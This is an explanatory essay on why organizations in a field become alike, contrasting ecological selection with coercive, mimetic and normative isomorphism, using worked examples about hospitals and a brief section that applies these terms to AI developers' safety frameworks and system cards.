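# Institutional isomorphism and ecological selection as explanations of organizational similarity

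## What it means for organizations to be alike

Organizations in the same line of work tend to resemble one another, often in ways the work does not seem to require. Sociologists have studied this resemblance intensively since the late 1970s, mostly within two traditions. Organizational ecologists track how many organizations of each kind open and close, and explain the resemblance by which ones survive. Institutionalists study the laws, models and professional standards that surround organizations, and explain the resemblance by how existing organizations change to fit these surroundings.

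Doctors or patients could own a hospital jointly, or a town could run it, but in every case surgery would require operating rooms. It is much less obvious why a hospital should need a board of trustees, a compliance office and a nursing hierarchy separate from the doctors', yet someone who knows one large American hospital's organization chart will recognize most of the next one's. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell argued that once a recognized area of activity has taken shape, "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them." Each hospital director reorganizes for reasons that seem good locally, and the hospitals become more alike.

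### Form, population and field

An organizational form is the set of core features that makes organizations the same kind. In 1984 the organizational ecologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman listed four such features: the mission, the form of authority (including what the organization and its members exchange), the basic technology for turning inputs into outputs, and the general marketing strategy. A general hospital's mission, for example, might be to treat the sick of a district. Administrators and physicians would share authority, the technology would be inpatient medicine and surgery, and the marketing strategy would be to serve whoever arrives with insurance or a public entitlement.

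Hannan later changed his mind about the list. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003) called the restriction to four features unfounded and noted that researchers had treated a very wide variety of features as core. They preferred to look at what else has to change when one feature does. After General Motors adopted a decentralized structure in 1920, it had to rework its product policy, means of coordination and financial policy, which is a good sign that the structure was a core feature. The four features are still a useful but incomplete checklist.

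A population is all the organizations of one form that depend on the same resources. Researchers can count the organizations in a population, whereas a form is an abstraction. *Identities, Genres, and Organizational Forms* (Hsu and Hannan 2005) describes the standard approach, which treats a population as a form as it exists in a particular place and period. The general hospitals of Ohio since 1950 would be one example.

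An organizational field is wider and includes different kinds of organizations. It consists of the producers, suppliers, customers, regulators and professional bodies that make up a recognized area of activity. The field around those Ohio hospitals includes insurers, medical schools, drug companies, nurses' associations and the state health department. A medical school need not resemble an insurer, but both may push hospitals in the same direction.

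Drawing the boundary of a form is harder than these definitions suggest. Hsu and Hannan concede that researchers agree on little here, and that many use industry categories because their data come from archives that cover whole industries. They propose defining a form by the features that audiences (customers, critics, regulators, employees) expect of its members and penalize them for lacking. In classical French cuisine, for example, the chef was a background employee of the restaurant's owner and the menu was very long; in nouvelle cuisine, the chef was the center of the operation and the menu was short. An industry register would list both kinds of establishment as restaurants. If a researcher treats them as one population, the spread of nouvelle cuisine at first makes that population more varied, but if the researcher treats them as two, each can stay as uniform as before while one grows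 at the other's expense. Whether a study finds that restaurants are becoming more alike therefore depends partly on how the researcher defines the population before collecting any data.

### Hawley's principle of isomorphism

Isomorphism means "same shape". The sociologist Amos Hawley gave the word its meaning in this literature in his 1968 encyclopedia article *Ecology*. He wrote that units facing the same environmental conditions "acquire a similar form of organization," as do units that meet those conditions indirectly, through a key unit on which they all depend.

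Hawley's explanation was that units in this position have to accept standard terms of communication and standard procedures, and in doing so develop similar internal arrangements. For example, if one insurer pays for most operations in a region's hospitals, each hospital must describe treatments in the insurer's categories to be paid. It then needs people to translate patients' charts into those categories and people to argue when the insurer refuses a claim. As a result, every hospital could end up with much the same billing department.

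Hawley recognized that size limits how alike organizations can be. A large unit can employ its own accountants, lawyers and engineers, while a small one has to buy those services from specialists. A rural hospital, for example, may have no billing department because it pays an outside firm. Comparing its organization chart with that of a hospital that has one would show a difference, even though both hospitals carry out the same functions. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to compare departments or functions.

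Hawley wrote as though units adjust to their conditions, and when he stated the principle he did not say what happens to a unit that fails to adjust. Ecologists later filled that gap by appealing to selection, and institutionalists by appealing to pressures to conform.

### Measuring convergence

Organizations converge when they vary less over time on some stated feature. DiMaggio and Powell proposed measuring convergence by choosing some indicators and checking whether their standard deviation across the organizations falls. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical organization is from the average. The choice of indicators depends on the field and on what the investigator wants to know.

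Convergence means that organizations become more alike over time, so showing it requires measuring the same indicator on at least two dates. A researcher who visits fifty hospitals in a single year and finds them nearly identical has shown only that they are similar. The hospitals may have been this similar since they opened, because their founders worked from one template, or they may once have been even more alike and now be drifting apart.

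Measuring the standard deviation at two dates can show that it fell, but not why. The invented figures below give the percentage of board seats that physicians hold in five hospitals.

| Hospital | At the start | Later, if hospitals change | Later, if two hospitals close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | closed |
| B | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| E | 90 | 60 | closed |
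| Standard deviation | 28.3 | 7.1 | 16.3 |

In the last column, the variation has fallen by more than two fifths even though no hospital has changed. New hospitals can also reduce variation. If all five originals stayed open unchanged and five more opened with physicians in half the seats, the standard deviation would drop to 20. The measure DiMaggio and Powell suggested therefore tests for convergence, but a researcher needs other evidence to tell institutional isomorphism from selection.

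The table also shows why it matters which organizations are in the data. Suppose the records of A and E vanished when they closed. A historian working from the three survivors would find a standard deviation of 16.3 at both dates and conclude that nothing had changed. Hsu and Hannan warn that careful archival searches often turn up hundreds of organizations missing from published lists, and that these often differ substantially from the visible ones. A study of famous organizations is therefore likely to overstate how alike the whole population is.

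Standard deviation can mislead when it is used to compare practices that an organization either has or lacks. If a share *p* of hospitals has an ethics committee, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). It is 0.3 when a tenth of hospitals have one, rises to 0.5 when half do, and falls back to 0.3 when nine tenths do. A practice that spreads through a population therefore makes it more varied before making it more uniform. Someone who measured only at one tenth and at nine tenths would see no convergence, although most of the hospitals had changed. For such practices, it is better to report the share itself, year by year.

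Political scientists face the same problem when they compare the laws of different countries, and they have divided the idea further. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and Conditions of Cross-National Policy Convergence*, separate the degree of convergence from its direction and scope. Degree is how much more alike the cases have become, direction is whether the average moved up or down, and scope is how many cases and policies the process reached. These distinctions apply easily to organizations. Hospitals can converge on strict or lax hygiene, and the standard deviation could be the same either way.

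### Why so many kinds, and why so similar

In 1977 Hannan and Freeman asked "why are there so many kinds of organizations?", which sounds like the opposite of DiMaggio and Powell's question. Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, argue that the contrast is an illusion because both questions concern one continuum, from a setting where every organization is unique to one where all are identical, and whoever explains one end has to explain the other. The remaining questions are how much variety there is and what raises or lowers it.

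This seems right for any fixed set of organizations and any fixed feature, but less clearly right for what the two traditions usually study. Hsu and Hannan distinguish changes in the mix of organizations within forms from changes in the set of forms, and the two can move in opposite directions. American health care gained a new form, the health-maintenance organization, which combines insurance with care, when public authorities specified part of its design and rewarded those who adopted it. General hospitals could have grown more uniform over the same period while the field as a whole came to hold more kinds of organization. An ecologist would then report rising diversity and an institutionalist rising similarity, and both would be correct. A claim that organizations are becoming more alike is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set of organizations and the feature being compared.

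### The rival explanations

A real fall in variation among organizations has at least three possible explanations. Competitive selection produces convergence when organizations with certain features fail more often than others, or when founders start fewer organizations with those features. Institutional isomorphism produces convergence when existing organizations change to fit the rules, models and norms of their field. They may do this because someone they depend on demands it, because they copy apparent successes, or because their staff have the same professional training. Organizations can also become alike without either process, if they all had the same technical problem and separately worked out the same solution.

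That last account is the null explanation, the one to keep until the evidence rules it out. Holzinger and Knill call it "independent problem-solving" and list it among five causes of convergence between countries, alongside imposition, legal harmonization, regulatory competition and communication across borders. Organizational researchers used to take something close to it for granted. According to Haveman and David, ecology and institutionalism both began as corrections to theories of the 1960s and early 1970s in which managers could survey the environment, work out what it required and change the organization accordingly. If managers were that capable, hospitals with the same problems would come to look alike without selection or social pressure.

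For some features, the null explanation is enough. Hospitals sterilize surgical instruments because patients otherwise die of infections, and a hospital cut off from all the others would have strong reason to start. We would expect a hospital to adopt the practice when it meets the problem, whatever its neighbors do, and a hospital without the problem not to adopt it. We would also expect hospitals to differ wherever the problem allows more than one solution. Two hospitals can both sterilize instruments without having a common source for the practice. If their infection manuals have the same chapters in the same order and the same unusually specific cutoff, they probably do have a common source, but it might be a regulator or a supplier, so the hospitals may not have copied each other.

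Organizations' reasons for adopting a practice can also change as it spreads. In the studies that Haveman and David review, early adopters of a new structure tend to have real problems of control and coordination that they hope it will solve. Later adoption depends less on these problems, and organizations adopt the structure because it has become the accepted way to do things. Busch and Jörgens (2005) argue similarly in *The International Sources of Policy Convergence* that if the convergence of government policies is a process over time, several mechanisms have probably contributed at different points. Independent problem-solving could therefore explain why the first ten hospitals adopted a practice but not why the next hundred did, and a study that pooled them all would obscure this difference.

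### The same terms for AI developers

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large general-purpose AI models. Their field also includes chip makers, cloud providers, business customers, regulators and outside testers. Several developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Developers often publish a system card with a new model, reporting what the model can do, how the company tested it and what protections it added. A safety norm is an expectation, shared among developers, that they will take certain precautions of this kind before or during a model's release. Convergence among companies needs to be measured separately from convergence among their models, since two firms with nearly identical frameworks may still release models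 that behave quite differently.

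## How competitive selection makes organizations alike

Hannan and Freeman (1977), in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, took up the case Hawley had left open. They argued that an organization that does not adjust tends to fail, and that organizations of another form take over the resources it was using. They accepted that managers have strategies and that organizations sometimes adapt, but they doubted that adaptation explains most of the variety among organizations. Failing churches, they pointed out, do not turn into shops. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

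- Organizations that depend on the same resources come in different forms.
- After an organization's founding, its core features change slowly or not at all.
- The customers, money and skilled staff that these organizations need are limited.
- In a given environment, some forms fail more often than others or attract fewer founders.
- The more successful forms therefore make up a growing share of the population, even if no single organization changes.

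The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that there was little variety to explain, citing the American car industry, where General Motors, Ford and Chrysler are much alike. Carroll (1984), in *Organizational Ecology*, replied that Perrow had overlooked small specialist car makers and most of the industry's history. In 1910 the industry had more than 200 firms. We would expect three similar survivors if selection had removed most of the rest, but also if the three had copied one another.

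### Why core features resist change

Hannan and Freeman called this resistance structural inertia. Some of it comes from inside the organization. Buildings, equipment and specialized staff are hard to put to another use. Leaders get incomplete information about what their own departments do. Reorganizing moves resources between departments, and the departments that lose them object at once, while the benefits arrive later and are spread across the whole organization. Members also come to share a view of what the organization is for, which gives opponents of a change principles to appeal to and keeps some options from being considered. Few research universities facing a drop in enrollment, for example, would seriously consider giving up teaching.

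Other pressures against change come from outside the organization. Legal and financial barriers make it hard to enter a new line of work or leave an old one. Information about the environment costs most to gather when conditions are unstable, which is when leaders need it most. An organization may also lose legitimacy by changing, as a state university might if it dropped its undergraduate programs. Finally, a strategy that would work for one organization may fail when many rivals adopt it. A hospital might do well by opening the only heart clinic in a city, but not if five others open one in the same year.

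Some parts of an organization are more rigid than others. Carroll notes that Hannan and Freeman later applied the argument mainly to core features, which left organizations freer to adapt their other features than the 1977 article had suggested. A hospital, for example, can replace its scheduling software without becoming a different kind of hospital.

### Competition for the same resources

To show how limited resources could produce similarity, Hannan and Freeman borrowed a model of competing species from biology. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the numbers of organizations of two forms. The growth of the first population is

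d*X*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*X*₁(*k*₁ − *X*₁ − α₁₂*X*₂)/*k*₁

and the equation for the second has the same shape. Here *k*₁ is the number of organizations of the first form that the environment could support if they had it to themselves, and *r*₁ is how fast that population grows when it is far below this limit. The coefficient α₁₂ measures how much room each organization of the second form takes from the first. If it is 1, a rival of the other form takes as much room as another organization of one's own form.

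The two forms can coexist only if α₂₁ < *k*₂/*k*₁ < 1/α₁₂. If both coefficients are 0.5 because the forms serve partly different customers, they can coexist as long as each limit is less than twice the other. If the forms use exactly the same resources, both coefficients are 1, and the ratio would have to be both greater than 1 and less than 1. No stable mixture is then possible, and the form with the higher limit eventually replaces the other.

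Hannan and Freeman drew from this a selectionist version of Hawley's principle. If two populations use the same resources and differ in one characteristic, the population with the characteristic less suited to the environment will usually disappear. The model also helps explain variety, because an environment with more kinds of resources can support more forms. Hannan and Freeman acknowledged that no real population follows these equations exactly. The model shows what competition would do under stated conditions, so researchers still have to find out whether a particular industry comes close to meeting them.

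### An example with two forms

A simpler calculation shows how a population can change even if its members do not. Suppose 100 firms compete in an industry. Half have form A, which has a yearly failure rate of 20%, and half have form B, which has a rate of 5%. New firms replace the ones that fail, and their founders copy each form in proportion to its share of the survivors.

After one year, 40 A firms and an average of 47.5 B firms remain. A's share of the survivors is 40/87.5, or 45.7%, and the new firms are split between A and B in the same proportion. The ratio of A firms to B firms falls each year to 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, of its previous value. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation, counting A as 1 and B as 0.

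| Year | Odds of A to B | A's share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 45.7% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 29.7% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 15.2% | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 3.1% | 0.17 |

By year twenty the industry is nearly uniform, although no firm has changed its form. About 18 of the original B firms are still open, but probably at most one of the original A firms is. The standard deviation barely changes in the first five years, even though A's share falls by two fifths in that time.

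The speed of selection depends on the gap between the failure rates. In the example, the odds halve about every four years. If A firms failed at 6% a year instead of 20%, halving the odds would take about 65 years. For comparison, Hannan and Freeman cited estimates that a little over 8% of small American firms disappeared each year. A high failure rate makes an industry more uniform only if some forms fail more often than others.

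The result also depends on which form founders choose. If half of all new firms took form A no matter how badly A firms were doing, A's share would stop falling at 20%. Carroll thought the focus on failure was potentially the most serious problem with the empirical work of the time, because selection works through births as well as deaths. He cited a study of restaurants in which Freeman and Hannan found it hard to imagine entrepreneurs founding short-lived types of firm at disproportionately high rates. That is a reasonable guess, but founders can be badly informed or overconfident, so it would be better to count the foundings.

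### Why selection might favor inertia

In their 1977 article, Hannan and Freeman treated inertia mainly as a reason why organizations could not adapt. In 1984 they argued that selection itself makes organizations hard to change. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, set out the steps of this argument. Modern societies favor organizations that are reliable and accountable, which means they perform consistently and can give a rational account of what they did. To do this, an organization has to reproduce its structure from day to day, with the same roles, procedures and lines of authority. But this also makes the structure hard to change. If reliable organizations fail less often, the survivors will tend over time to be the rigid ones.

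Kelly and Amburgey (1991) presented the theory as a causal chain. Standardized routines and institutionalization (roughly, members coming to take the structure for granted) make a structure reproducible. Reproducibility produces inertia, which makes attempts at core change less likely, and such attempts raise the risk of failure. They illustrated accountability with a care provider that could show that its doctors had followed accepted forms of treatment. A clinic that rewrote its procedures every few months would find this difficult, even if each version were better than the last.

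Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, turned the idea into a formal theorem that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. The effect is stronger when organizations are intricate and when their members cannot easily see how one part depends on another, because a change in such an organization is likely to set off further, unplanned changes. But the theorem only shows what follows from its assumptions, and the underlying theory assumes that reorganizing is dangerous.

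Evidence on age and failure weakens the 1984 argument. According to that argument, structures become more reproducible as organizations get older, so older organizations should fail less often. Early studies of newspapers, labor unions and semiconductor manufacturers found this pattern. However, older organizations also tend to be larger, and larger ones fail less. In a study of New York credit unions that Haveman and David describe, failure fell with age when size was ignored but rose with age once the researchers took size into account. Haveman and David report a consensus that failure rates generally fall with size and rise with age. Inertia might still protect organizations of the same age and size, but simply comparing young and old organizations no longer supports the theory.

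### Selection, adaptation and efficiency

Whether a change counts as selection or adaptation depends on the unit of analysis. A hospital that tries three admission procedures and keeps one has adapted by selecting among procedures. Similarly, a health system that loses its inefficient hospitals and gains better ones has adapted through selection among hospitals. Hannan and Freeman thought the distinction was clear enough once the researcher had chosen the unit. When ecologists refer to competitive selection, they mean selection among organizations.

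Some cases are hard to classify. Carroll counts merger and radical transformation, as well as dissolution, as ways in which selection can eliminate an organization. This makes some sense, since a college that becomes a conference center has left the population of colleges. But if researchers record every such transformation as the death of one organization and the birth of another, adaptation will look exactly like selection. To find out whether organizations change, researchers have to record transformations separately from closures.

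Selection is also easy to confuse with efficiency. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) traces one version of the link between the two to the economist Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that economists could predict which firms would survive without assuming that managers knew what they were doing. Alchian expected the survivors to be better than the failures, though not necessarily the best possible. In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that firms that happened to act as if they were maximizing profits would prosper while others lost resources. If Friedman were right, we could infer that a common form was efficient.

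Hannan and Freeman did not make that inference. In their account the environment does the optimizing, and it may select for something other than what a manager or an economist would call good performance. When the American government rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in the early 1970s, for example, political connections became one of the things that helped a firm survive. Amburgey and Rao (1996), in *Organizational Ecology*, quote Carroll's later remark that only "a vulgar interpretation" of the theory treats efficiency and effectiveness as the sole criteria of selection. Political, social and cultural criteria can also matter, so a form may spread because regulators license it or because banks will lend to organizations that adopt it.

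A form that does well in one place may do badly in another. Hannan and Freeman discuss a study of construction firms by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. Bureaucratic firms have a large administrative staff that costs about the same all year, but in many places demand for building falls in winter. Firms that rely on skilled craftsmen pay higher wages, but they can hire and lay off workers with the seasons. Hannan and Freeman expected more bureaucratic firms and more prefabricated housing where building is less seasonal. Selection would then make builders within each region more alike while keeping the regions different.

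### Weak survivors and old giants

Some inefficient organizations last for decades, which is a good objection to Friedman but a weaker one to Hannan and Freeman, who never said that survivors must be efficient. It also matters for convergence, since a population in which weak forms survive may never become uniform. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes several ways weak forms can survive. In simulations by Carroll and Harrison, competition took a very long time to settle, and in many cases a weaker strategy that gained an early foothold was never displaced. William Barnett argued that large organizations have institutional advantages that protect them even when they compete badly, and found that the large survivors in his data were weaker competitors as a result. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, performance depends partly on luck, and selection can work against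 the most skilled firms if luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme.

Perrow made the related objection that large organizations rarely die. If so, selection might matter only while an industry is young and its firms are small. Hannan and Freeman compared the 1955 and 1975 lists of the 500 largest American industrial firms and found only 268 firms on both. Carroll repeats this figure as evidence that large organizations are not secure, but the details weaken that evidence. Of the other 232 firms on the 1955 list, 122 had disappeared in mergers, 109 had dropped off the list, and one, a Cuban sugar company, had gone into liquidation. A firm can drop out of the top 500 without failing, and a merged firm may keep much of its structure, so the comparison shows a lot of turnover in rank and ownership but very few deaths.

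The evidence is better over longer periods and for smaller organizations. Carroll cites a history of American colleges in 16 states, which found that 412 of the 516 founded between the pre-Civil War period and 1927 had closed. He also notes that the number of American school districts fell from 127,108 in 1930 to 15,174 in 1974. This shows that public bodies can disappear in large numbers, but the decline resulted from consolidation, so it is not good evidence of competition.

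Hannan and Freeman also replied that large organizations usually start small, which seems to me the stronger argument. If selection among small firms is intense, and the survivors' structures harden as they grow, then large firms may be alike because of failures long before. Hannan and Freeman suggested that a critical moment comes when an organization outgrows the control of a single owner or manager, since how it delegates authority then may shape it for a long time. However, early selection may leave both forms in the population. In the two-form example, if A and B firms began to fail at the same rate after year five, A's share would stay at 29.7%. Hannan and Freeman also conceded that their models, which rely on chance events averaging out over many organizations, are less useful for a handful of very large ones.

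### What happens to organizations that change

Organizations do sometimes change their core features. Carroll, who in 1988 still contrasted ecology with theories of adaptation, called adaptive change severely constrained but "not impossible, or even rare." By 1990, according to Amburgey and Rao, ecologists were studying change within organizations alongside founding and failure. Haveman and David add that organizations that have changed before are more likely to change again, apparently because they have learned how. Ecological theory therefore needs change to be uncommon enough, or dangerous enough, that births and deaths account for most of the similarity among organizations.

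To measure the danger, ecologists separate two effects. The process effect is the disruption of changing at all, because staff have to learn new routines and managers spend time reorganizing instead of running the organization. The content effect depends on whether the new arrangement suits the environment better than the old one. A hospital that moves from inpatient to outpatient surgery may lose money for two years because of the move and still be better off in the long run. Haveman and David conclude that change generally harms organizations, but they note that some benefited from diversifying after a large shift in external conditions, and that ties to state and community institutions protected others.

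These effects are difficult to estimate because organizations do not change at random. Poor performance often prompts change, and it can also cause organizations to fail. Organizations that change may therefore fail more often because they were already in trouble. A second statistical problem can make change look better than it is. A radio station that usually has 5% of the local audience but falls to 3% in an unlucky year would probably recover to about 5% if it did nothing. If it instead changes its format and recovers to 4%, a comparison of before and after shows a gain of one percentage point, even though the change left its share one point lower than it would otherwise have been.

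Greve (1999), in *The effect of core change on performance*, tried to separate the effect of change from this kind of recovery. He studied format changes at American radio stations between 1984 and 1992 and found that they reduced performance, measured by market share, as the theory of inertia predicts. According to Haveman and David, however, his results show that change usually harms organizations that are already performing well, while poorly performing ones may benefit.

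Economists studying the same industry have been more positive about change. Romeo and Dick (2005), in *The Effect of Format Changes and Ownership Consolidation on Radio Station Outcomes*, found that format changes often helped stations perform better, but were less likely to help when the new format was already crowded. The two studies may be compatible if most stations that changed were weak and had little to lose. Either way, the two studies make it hard to argue that core change is always a mistake.

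The effects of change also depend on which feature an organization changes. Haveman and David describe a study of young high-technology firms in California, in which firms that changed their basic employment model grew more slowly in market value and failed more often. Bringing in a chief executive from outside also slowed growth but did not affect the failure rate. These findings fit the idea that some features are more central than others, and that investors and employees react badly when a firm stops being what they thought it was.

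Greve's result only partly supports the theory of selection. Successful organizations have good reason to stay as they are, so a successful form should be stable. But the organizations that selection would otherwise remove have the most to gain from changing, and some may change before they fail.

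## How coercive, mimetic and normative pressure make organizations alike

Hannan and Freeman were mostly interested in organizations that fail, so they left open what a struggling organization becomes if it changes in time to survive. DiMaggio and Powell thought it usually comes to resemble other organizations in its field. Adaptation is central to their account, but they saw managers as choosing among the few options that seem reasonable to people in their position, not as far-sighted strategists. They tried to explain why there are so few options.

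The "iron cage" in DiMaggio and Powell's title comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who gave three reasons for the spread of bureaucracy: competition between firms, competition between states, and middle-class demands for equal treatment under the law. Weber considered competition between firms the most important. DiMaggio and Powell thought that by the late twentieth century bureaucracy was already widespread, yet organizations kept growing more alike, now mainly because of the state and the professions.

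### How sensible decisions add up to sameness

The argument applies only once a field has taken shape, through a process DiMaggio and Powell called structuration. In this process, organizations deal with one another more often, some come to dominate and others form alliances, everyone has more information to handle, and people realize that they are in the same line of work. Before a field takes shape, the organizations in it can vary widely. American textbook publishing, for example, began with many kinds of firm and ended with two, the large bureaucratic generalist and the small specialist.

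Early adopters of a practice usually have practical reasons for it, while later ones mostly want the legitimacy it now brings. DiMaggio and Powell cite research on civil service reform in American cities, which found that a city's size and number of immigrants helped predict early but not late adoption.

A practice can spread in this way without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a patient-safety department costs a hospital 10 units a year, and ten hospitals would get technical benefits from it worth 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. On technical grounds, only the first should set one up. Now suppose that donors, accreditors and nurses start to expect such a department, so that a hospital adopting one gains an extra 1.5 units for each hospital that already has one. The second hospital now gets 10.5 units and adopts, the third gets 11, and so on until the tenth gets 14.5, nearly all of it from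 conforming. Together the hospitals spend 100 units a year on technical benefits worth 56.

The outcome is also sensitive to small changes. If the second hospital's technical benefit had been 8 instead of 9, it would have gained only 9.5, and the department would have stayed in one hospital. If the reward for conforming is a better chance at a fixed pool of grants, that advantage disappears once all ten hospitals have the department, although any hospital that then closed it would be worse off.

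DiMaggio and Powell argued that organizations will go on conforming even without evidence that it makes them more efficient internally. Conformity can improve performance, but often because others reward the similarity. A conventional organization is easier to do business with, attracts career-minded staff, and fits the categories that grant-makers use. Hospitals, for example, compete for doctors, who bring the patients. According to the sociologist Mary Fennell, a hospital may add a service because other hospitals in the region offer it, whether or not its own patients need it.

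### Coercive pressure

Coercive pressure comes from those an organization depends on and from expectations in the wider society. It can feel like force, persuasion or an invitation to collude. The simplest case is a law. Manufacturers install pollution controls to comply with environmental regulations, and nonprofits hire accountants to satisfy the tax authorities. Legal requirements tend to be inflexible because they cover whole classes of organizations and the politicians who write them often do not experience the results.

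Private funders can have the same effect. DiMaggio and Powell cite Michael Sedlak's study of United Charities, which in the 1930s changed the structures, methods and philosophies of the social service agencies that depended on its support, and made them more alike. Parent companies also make their subsidiaries more alike when they require them to use compatible budgets and accounts.

An organization may develop a hierarchy without being ordered to, because an outside body needs a counterpart it can recognize. The sociologist Ann Swidler studied free schools, which tried to do without a formal hierarchy. The district superintendent needed someone to negotiate with, so the schools came under pressure to name a "principal." Carl Milofsky found that neighborhood associations, many of them committed to participatory democracy, developed hierarchies to win support from hierarchical donor organizations.

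Coercive isomorphism is hard to distinguish from resource dependence, in which an organization complies with whoever controls money or supplies that it cannot easily get elsewhere. In a 2023 lecture that reused the article's title, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell listed the objections he would raise if he were reviewing the article today, and the first was that coercive isomorphism sounds like resource dependence.

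The two ideas explain somewhat different things. Dependence explains why an agency obeys its funder, but not why the funder wants a board, a budget committee and an executive director. If several unconnected funders ask for these things because they share an idea of what a serious charity looks like, that idea explains why agencies with different funders become alike. We would also expect an agency that shares the idea to keep the structure when it no longer needs the money, whereas one that had only been obeying would drop whatever it found burdensome. The United Charities case cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the agencies had a powerful funder in common and dependence alone could explain why they became alike.

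Subsidies are another hard case. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, imagine organizations that replace one structure with another because the state pays them to. They do so to control their costs, not because they are forced to, are uncertain or feel morally obliged. Boxenbaum and Jonsson think it far-fetched to call the resulting similarity institutional isomorphism, because legitimacy played no part in it. This seems right for a pure cash incentive, but many subsidies also define what a proper recipient looks like. American health-maintenance organizations fall somewhere in between, since public authorities partly specified their design and then rewarded it.

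### Mimetic pressure

Organizations are more likely to copy others when they do not understand their own technology, when their goals are vague, or when their environment is uncertain. If a problem has unclear causes and no obvious solution, looking at what others have done is an easy way to find something workable. DiMaggio and Powell add that when members disagree about what their organization is for, seriously analyzing its goals could be painful, and copying a respected organization lets them avoid doing so.

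The organization being copied may not know or approve. Employees who change jobs can take its practices with them, and trade associations and consulting firms can also spread them. In DiMaggio and Powell's most striking example, the Japanese government of the late nineteenth century sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France and the navy and postal system in Britain. A century later, American companies worried about productivity were copying Japanese quality circles, in which groups of workers meet to solve production problems. The companies did this partly to show that they were trying to improve.

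Copying makes a field more uniform only if organizations copy the same few models. DiMaggio and Powell thought they often do, because new organizations imitate old ones and large organizations all hire consultants from the same small group of firms. Structure spreads more easily than strategy because outsiders can see it.

Their main American example is a large public television station that reorganized into divisions on the advice of consultants. Its managers doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and some divisions duplicated each other's work. But the managers were confident that companies that sponsored programs or might become joint-venture partners would take the change as a sign that a sleepy nonprofit was becoming businesslike.

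This is an odd example of copying under uncertainty, since the managers had a fairly clear opinion of the structure and knew whom they wanted to impress. The case looks even less like simple imitation in *The Iron Cage Redux*, a later essay by the same authors looking back on their 1983 article. According to Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the essay explains that New York's WNET, apparently the same station, had lost government funding under the Reagan administration and was trying not to upset its critics in Washington. It was therefore under coercive pressure as well as mimetic and normative pressure. The 1983 article had already warned that researchers would not always be able to tell the three pressures apart.

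Copying can also be a sensible way to learn. Suppose a new ward layout is as likely to work as not, and each hospital can run a small trial that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Two hospitals run trials, get good results and adopt the layout. A third sees this, runs its own trial and gets a bad result. It should still adopt, because two good results and one bad one leave a 60% chance that the layout works. A fourth hospital learns nothing from the third's decision, since the third would have adopted either way, so it should also adopt whatever its own trial shows. Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred hospitals could end up with the same layout because of the first two trials, with a 31% chance that it does not work. Every hospital would have been trying to find out what works, even though from outside this would look like mindless conformity.

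Organizations may also adopt a standard just because others use it. If neighboring hospitals share a format for medical records, a hospital that adopts it can read the files of transferred patients. Its managers do not need to think the format is especially good or the other hospitals are well run.

These explanations differ in what would make an organization drop a practice. A hospital that was learning from others should drop it if their results turn bad. A hospital that wanted compatible records should switch when its neighbors do. One that was copying prestigious hospitals should keep the practice for as long as they do, even if the results are poor. The speed of adoption is much less useful for telling the explanations apart because, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out, learning and bandwagons can also make a practice spread faster and faster. They would also want evidence that norms,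 beliefs or laws had changed.

### Normative pressure

Normative pressure comes mainly from the professions. DiMaggio and Powell describe professionalization as the effort by members of an occupation to define their own methods and working conditions, control who enters the occupation, and justify their autonomy. Professionalization makes organizations alike because universities give future managers and specialists the same training, and professional networks spread new models from one organization to another. This creates a pool of nearly interchangeable people, who may act alike even in organizations with different traditions.

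Hiring and promotion make managers more alike. Organizations recruit from rivals and from a few schools, require the same credentials, and often choose their top executives from finance or legal departments. The people who reach the top are hard to tell apart. James C. March and James G. March found that school superintendents in Wisconsin were so alike in background and outlook that their further careers looked random. People who differed from the usual recruits, such as women stockbrokers or Black insurance executives, were likely to go through intensive socialization on the job.

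Filtering does not always make a whole field more uniform, because socialization can preserve the differences between organizations if each trains its staff in its own way. Socialization makes organizations more alike when staff learn through trade association workshops, consulting projects and professional journals, which reach people across the field.

Professional norms are easy to confuse with general social pressure. Boxenbaum and Jonsson define normative pressure broadly, as pressure to do what people widely consider proper or even a moral duty. DiMaggio and Powell kept the category mainly for professions and classed the expectations of the wider society as coercive. In their sense, a company that opens a diversity office because customers and newspapers expect one is responding to coercive pressure. The pressure is normative if the company opens the office because its personnel managers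 learned in their training that a good company has one. In that case, such offices should appear where those managers work, even if the public is not paying attention.

Coercive and normative pressure often act together. DiMaggio and Powell note that an outside body can require an organization to perform some task and specify which profession must perform it. For example, a tax authority might require a nonprofit to have its accounts audited, which brings in accountants. The accountants bring their profession's ideas about budgets and controls, including some that the authority did not require.

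Professionals can also slow the spread of a practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study in which mutual fund companies with a strong group of financial analysts were much slower to offer index funds, which challenged the analysts' norms. Because this group was stronger in some companies than others, professional norms made the companies less alike, at least for a while.

### The twelve hypotheses

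DiMaggio and Powell turned the argument into twelve hypotheses, each assuming that other things are equal, and left them for others to test. In the table, A marks hypotheses about single organizations, and B marks hypotheses about whole fields. The predictor is the factor that DiMaggio and Powell expected to increase similarity.

| | Predictor | Expected effect | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | Greater dependence on another organization | More like that organization | Coercive |
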